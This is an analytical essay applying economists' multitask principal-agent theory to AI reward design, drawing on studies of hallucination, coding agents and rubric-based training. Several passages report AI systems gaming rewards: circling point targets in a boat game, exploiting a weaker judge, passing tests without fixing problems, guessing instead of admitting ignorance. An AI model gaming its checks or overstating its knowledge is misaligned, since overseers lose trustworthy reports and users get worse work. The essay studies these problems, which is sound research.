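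This weakens one argument for expecting ever worse neglect from AI agents that use many tools. Five tools can interact in 10 pairs and twenty tools in 190, so a testing budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of the interactions. But if the system retains some of the principal's goals, lower coverage can eventually reduce the loss. An overall score for the finished job may also reflect many interactions at once. A reward is always a single number, and the agent has an incentive to improve any quality whose improvement raises that number.

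The favorable result at zero coverage depends on the optimistic assumption that the system's own tendencies match the principal's priorities. If they do not, removing the reward leaves the system with the biases it already had.

### Does the analogy need a worker?

Unlike a human worker, an AI system earns no wage, does not get tired, has no dislike of risk, and has its goal set by its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this last difference, but reply that the goal a designer writes down may not be the one she has in mind. Once training on the written goal begins, the system's behaviour can work against her, even if the system is far too simple to resist correction. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) still includes incomplete contracting among the economic frameworks behind current alignment work.

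The principle can apply to an AI even though it earns no wage and does not tire. In the 1991 model, the cost of effort limits how much the agent does and makes the tasks compete. A fixed budget has the same two effects. Neglect requires only unequal rewards at the margin and a scarce input, such as training time, model capacity, or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a contract model by Sreenivas and Larson in which the agent chooses a level of effort such as a token budget. The principle predicts no neglect where qualities do not compete for anything scarce. For example, a polite answer need not be longer than a rude one, so a reward for accuracy alone gives a model little reason to become rude.

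The absence of risk aversion undercuts part of the driving example. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a weaker reward for speed because rewards for cooperative driving are unreliable. In the linear model, random noise in one measure justifies a lower rate on another only because the agent dislikes risk. If the agent is indifferent to risk and the measure of cooperation is noisy but right on average, the designer should reward both speed and cooperation at full value. There is still a case for a weaker reward for speed if the measure of cooperation misses part of cooperative driving, or if its errors are systematic and the car can learn to exploit them.

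*Incentive-Responsive Agents* adds that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can respond to it. A worker who learns of a bonus can decide what to do about it, whereas in training the reward changes the policy itself, and the system need not know that a reward exists. The economic model therefore describes where training would lead if it ran to completion. If training stops earlier, or the system never tries the behaviour that would earn the most reward, there may be much less neglect than the model predicts.

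A more serious gap is that AI designers often lack knowledge that the 1991 model gives the principal. She knows every task the agent could do and how burdensome they are for him, and is only unable to observe how much of each he does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race, which nobody at OpenAI had anticipated. Economists can add circling to a model once they know about it, but the designers could not have used the model to foresee it. Agency theory therefore explains neglect of a known quality better than it predicts unfamiliar forms of gaming. It also usually assumes that someone can enforce the contract, which may not be true of a system that can interfere with its own training.

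### What the economic remedies become

The economists' main advice was to mute the incentive on the measured task. AI developers do something similar when they penalize a language model for drifting from the model they started with. They train it to maximize

expected reward − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where the divergence measures how much the probabilities of different responses have changed. The trained model then gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). Doubling β has the same effect as halving every reward, so the penalty works as a muted incentive. That equivalence is an inference from the formula. The penalty is also a blunter tool than the one Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed, because it weakens every reward at once, including any reward for a quality that is prone to neglect.

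The penalty also preserves the starting model's faults. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward as a contract with capped payments. It models the contract as a Stackelberg game, in which the reward provider commits to a reward and the language model then responds. In the paper's example, the starting model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90 per cent of the time and a neutral answer 10 per cent of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1 and these values as the rewards, the share of neutral answers rises only to 23 per cent, for an average utility of 1.23. Rewards of 0 for the left-leaning answer and 3 for the neutral one raise the share to 69 per cent and the average utility to 1.69.

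Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward under a cap gives the maximum to responses worth more to the user than a threshold, and nothing to responses worth less. The threshold equals the average utility that the resulting model delivers. In the example, with a cap of 3, the threshold is 1.69, which lies between the values of the two answers. The method also raised average reward in their tests on language models.

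In both this game and the 1991 multitask model, the best reward differs from the designer's own objective. In the game it exaggerates what the user wants, whereas in the 1991 model it is often lower than the task's value. The two results are compatible because they address different problems. Wang and colleagues assume that the reward provider can score everything the user values but has to overcome the starting model's bias. In the multitask model, the problem is a valuable task that nobody can score. If both problems are present, a stronger reward may correct the model's bias but also make it neglect the unscored task more.

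Another remedy was to forbid activities that compete with the task, as when a company blocks YouTube. The nearest counterpart in AI is to restrict what a system can do, for example by denying it a tool or access to certain files. This parallel is an inference and is imperfect. A ban stops a worker from spending time elsewhere but does not make her divide her working time well, and an agent that cannot delete files may still neglect to document its code.

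Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also compare AI reward design to economists' advice to sell the firm to the agent, so that he bears the full consequences of his work. For AI, this would mean giving the system the true human utility function, which nobody can write down. A partial version is to add measures of broader results to a narrow reward. They suggest that a system that labels photographs on a social network might also earn reward for the network's size and advertising revenue, and lose it for bad publicity. An offensive label could affect all of these even if it barely changed a narrow accuracy score. But these results also depend on many other things, so they may be weak evidence about any one label.

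Combining several models in one system may be a counterpart to splitting a job between workers. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) proves that copies of one model, each with a different reward, can sometimes produce a combined output that no single reward would get from one copy. For example, a designer who wants a reading list with a particular balance of topics, but can describe only broad subjects in her instructions, might ask each copy to focus on a different subject and then merge the lists. The paper cites Holmstrom and Milgrom on substitutes and complements, not on job design, so the link to splitting jobs is again an inference. Splitting also does not supply a missing measure. If nobody can score the quality of reasoning, a model that specializes in reasoning has no reward to learn from, and the designer has to rely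 on what it could already do.

The choice of starting model is therefore important. Chaigneau and Sahuguet advised firms to hire a manager who cares about what the firm cannot measure, and to tie her pay strongly to what it can. They do not discuss AI, but by analogy a designer could look for a starting model that already tends to show the qualities the reward function will leave out. The designer would still need a way to judge those qualities, but a few careful expert assessments might be enough to choose between two models, whereas training may need a score for each of many thousands of responses.

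## What trained AI systems do with qualities their reward leaves out

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* both apply the 1991 multitask model to AI alignment. It is easy to find trained models that fall short on qualities their reward omits, but harder to show that the reward caused the shortfall, and that it did so because the model neglected those qualities rather than gamed the reward.

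### Admitting ignorance

A language model that does not know an answer can say so or guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because the usual tests favour it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model has a 20 per cent chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer loses half a point, the guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 points on average, so "I don't know" scores higher.

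If each error loses d points, a guess is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds d/(1 + d), which is one third when d is 0.5. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A threshold of 90 per cent requires a penalty of 9 points. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

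The equal compensation principle applies here in a simple form. A model can give only one response to each question, so it must either guess or admit ignorance, and admitting ignorance scores lower. Guessing is also partly gaming, because a lucky guess is scored as knowledge the model doesn't have. But this argument covers only what the grading favours, since Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading schemes. They also show that models would make factual errors before any such grading began.

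Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then tested the models on problems with no solution. In one of these, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers on a blackboard. The problem gives the average of the remaining numbers but not the integer the list started from. A model with the standard training assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

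All four models refused fewer unanswerable questions after training. On one set of maths word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30 per cent to 8 per cent. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training, but replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" as a response to those.

| Model | Refusals, standard training | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on solvable problems (MATH-500), standard | Same, 10% unanswerable |
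|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% |

The smallest model did not learn to refuse until 30 per cent of its training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy fell more on some other tests, by up to 10 percentage points on a set of 40 competition problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on solvable problems was about 45 per cent, compared with 55 per cent under standard training. Some of that loss may come from having fewer solvable problems to learn from, which would be competition for a scarce input, and some from refusing too often. In a sample that Shi and colleagues checked by hand, about 13 per cent of the altered problems were faulty, so the training may have rewarded refusing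 some problems that did have an answer.

This is good evidence that what the reward covers changes how often a model admits ignorance, but weaker evidence that models neglect what the reward leaves out. The standard training set contained no deliberately unanswerable problems, so a model that could recognize them would have lost no reward by refusing them. The models more likely learned never to refuse, because refusing a solvable problem earned no reward, and then did the same with unanswerable problems. The second round of training also changed two things at once, rewarding refusals and giving the models unanswerable problems to practise on. It did more than restore lost behaviour, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up refusing far more often than it had before any of this training.

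The refusals also spread beyond maths. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99 per cent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that it reasons about the limits of its knowledge. But the factual test had no answerable questions, so a model that refused every question outside maths would have done just as well.

Other experiments change the reward for abstaining directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, and that a moderate reward can cut errors without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The reward was more extreme in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), where an expression of uncertainty earned as much as a correct answer. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, then abstained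 on 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3 per cent to 40.2 per cent.

On such questions, the model could have earned the full reward without risk by abstaining every time. The equal compensation principle therefore predicts that it would stop answering whenever it was less than certain. Training did make it abstain more often, but it still answered nearly half the questions and got most of those wrong.

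The leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks factual questions on many topics and reports how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it does not know. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59 per cent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

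These figures do not show why a model's guessing rate is low. The developer could have rewarded abstention, or the cause could be the starting model, the training examples or the instructions. More knowledgeable models do not always guess less. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, 10 points more than Argon, but had the higher guessing rate.

### Code that passes its tests

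Developers of coding agents can automatically reward code for passing tests, but it is much harder to automatically score its documentation or readability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suspected that agents would therefore be better at the parts of programming that tests can check. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken programmers on two large open-source projects an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time.

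METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions, one per task, and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and these needed an estimated 26 more minutes of human work on average.

| Problem found by reviewers | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
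| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as hard-to-read code | 64% | 50% |

The agent probably did not get these results by gaming the tests. It could not see the tests, so it could hardly have written code that satisfied them and did nothing else. METR also excluded several runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

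The pattern looks like neglect, but the table shows no sign of a trade-off between the tested function and the other qualities. If the agent had got its code to work by skimping on documentation, the submissions that passed the tests should have had worse documentation than those that failed. They did not, though four submissions are too few to settle the matter, and the tasks the agent passed may have been easier.

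In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code. They reviewed 296 submissions by five AI models from 2024 and 2025 and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the code. They approved only 68 per cent of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI code that passed the automatic tests. The pass rate was about 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted approval rate.

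The maintainers' reasons included poor style, damage to other parts of the project and failure to fix the original problem. Of these, only style is clearly a quality the tests leave out. When code passes the tests but does not fix the problem, the tests are a faulty measure of what they are meant to check. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, so those played no part this time.

Neither study shows that training caused the shortfall. METR did not compare a model before and after training that rewarded test results, or with a copy whose training also rewarded readable code. A model that had never learned a project's conventions would produce the same pattern. The agents also had a single attempt and no feedback, unlike most human programmers. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. If a reminder were enough to get an agent to write documentation, neglect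 would explain the omission better than inability.

Untested qualities can also improve from one model to the next. According to METR, the main advance from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. All five models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

### Criteria held out of the reward

Developers often use a list of criteria, called a rubric, to train models on open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice. Another language model, the judge, checks each answer against the rubric and turns the result into a reward. Researchers can also score the answers on criteria that were not in the reward, much as the secret inspectors in Fujian counted defects that did not affect anyone's pay.

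*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model for medical consultations with a reward that added up points for covering relevant material, and held out physicians' own criteria for testing. After training, the same judge scored the model's answers higher on coverage and lower on the physicians' criteria. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all of them. One of the trained model's answers, to a parent whose baby had a fever, ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question.

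Held-out scores fell, as they would if the model neglected the qualities its reward left out, but the fever answer suggests a different mechanism. The model had room to keep adding material that earned points, and doing so made the answer harder for a worried parent to use. In that case the qualities themselves conflict, because no answer can be both exhaustive and brief.

The trained model also gamed the judge somewhat. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the model's answer while a judge from a different family did not, up from about a quarter before training.

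*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with a weaker and a stronger judge, which offers a way to estimate how much each problem contributes. Judges without a rubric rated the overall quality of medical answers on a seven-point scale. Quality fell by 2.26 points when the model was trained with the weaker judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. The difference suggests that more than half of the decline with the weaker judge came from exploiting its mistakes. Most of the rest probably came from qualities the rubric left out, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness, although the stronger judge will have made some mistakes too.

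Held-out scores can rise before they fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with a weaker judge, and had a stronger judge grade answers to new questions every 20 steps. For the largest model, the stronger judge's medical score rose to 31.2 per cent by about step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The curve resembles that of the content recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but the cause is at least partly different. Both judges graded the same answers on the same criteria, so their growing disagreement suggests that the models were gaming the weaker judge.

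Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by dropping a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria from the reward at each step. This raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 7 points. The equal compensation principle does not explain the improvement, because random dropping does not change the criteria's average rewards relative to one another. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added noise stops the model from relying on any one criterion.

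*Autorubric* (2026) offers a possible case of complements. Rubric training taught a model to follow complicated instructions. On a separate test with nine types of instruction, scores held steady or rose for eight, with the largest gain, 4.5 percentage points, in punctuation. But this test measured much the same skill as the rubric, so the results show that the skill carried over to new instructions, not that training on one quality improved another that the reward left out.

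An unrewarded quality may also change for reasons unrelated to incentives. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trait earns no reward but is more common among good answers, so favouring good answers also favours the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found that training a model to show one trait changed others, and that a large part of the change did not depend on which trait the training targeted. Someone who simply compares a model before and after training can therefore mistake this general drift for neglect.

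### Models that know the payoffs

Another way to test the principle is to tell a trained model how many points each action earns. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let models choose between answering a question of their own for 0.35 points and giving up k points to uncover a danger hidden from their partner, which earned them a share α of the team's reward. When the partner was scripted, helping raised a model's score by α − k points, before subtracting the 0.35 points it missed by not answering its own question. So a model that cared only about its own points would help when α was greater than 0.35 + k.

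OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly this way. It never helped when α was just below the boundary and always helped when α was just above it, as the one-pool model predicts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of the decisions in which helping lost it points, although it ranked the payoffs correctly when asked. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. It resembles the teacher who enjoys class discussions in this respect. But Malenfant's test concerns how models respond to payoffs they can read, not how a reward changes them during training.

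### An experiment to isolate neglect

To isolate neglect, researchers could train three copies of a model on the same coding tasks, with the same number of training steps and the same limit on answer length. They would reward the first copy only for working code, the second for working code and good documentation, and the third for something unrelated to either, to measure drift. Human reviewers who had no part in the training would then score both qualities.

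If training causes neglect, the first copy should write better code than the third but worse documentation, and the second should give up some code quality to document its work. Relaxing the length limit should shrink these differences if length is the scarce input. If the first copy passed more tests but reviewers found its code no better, it would be gaming the tests. If its documentation was better than the third copy's, the two qualities would be complements. Researchers could also raise the reward for documentation in small steps. An abrupt change in the copy's behavior would support the one-pool model, while a gradual change would suggest that the qualities compete only in part or that the AI retains tendencies of its own.

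Shi and colleagues come closest to this design. They would need to give two copies of each model the unanswerable problems and reward refusals in only one copy to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practice.
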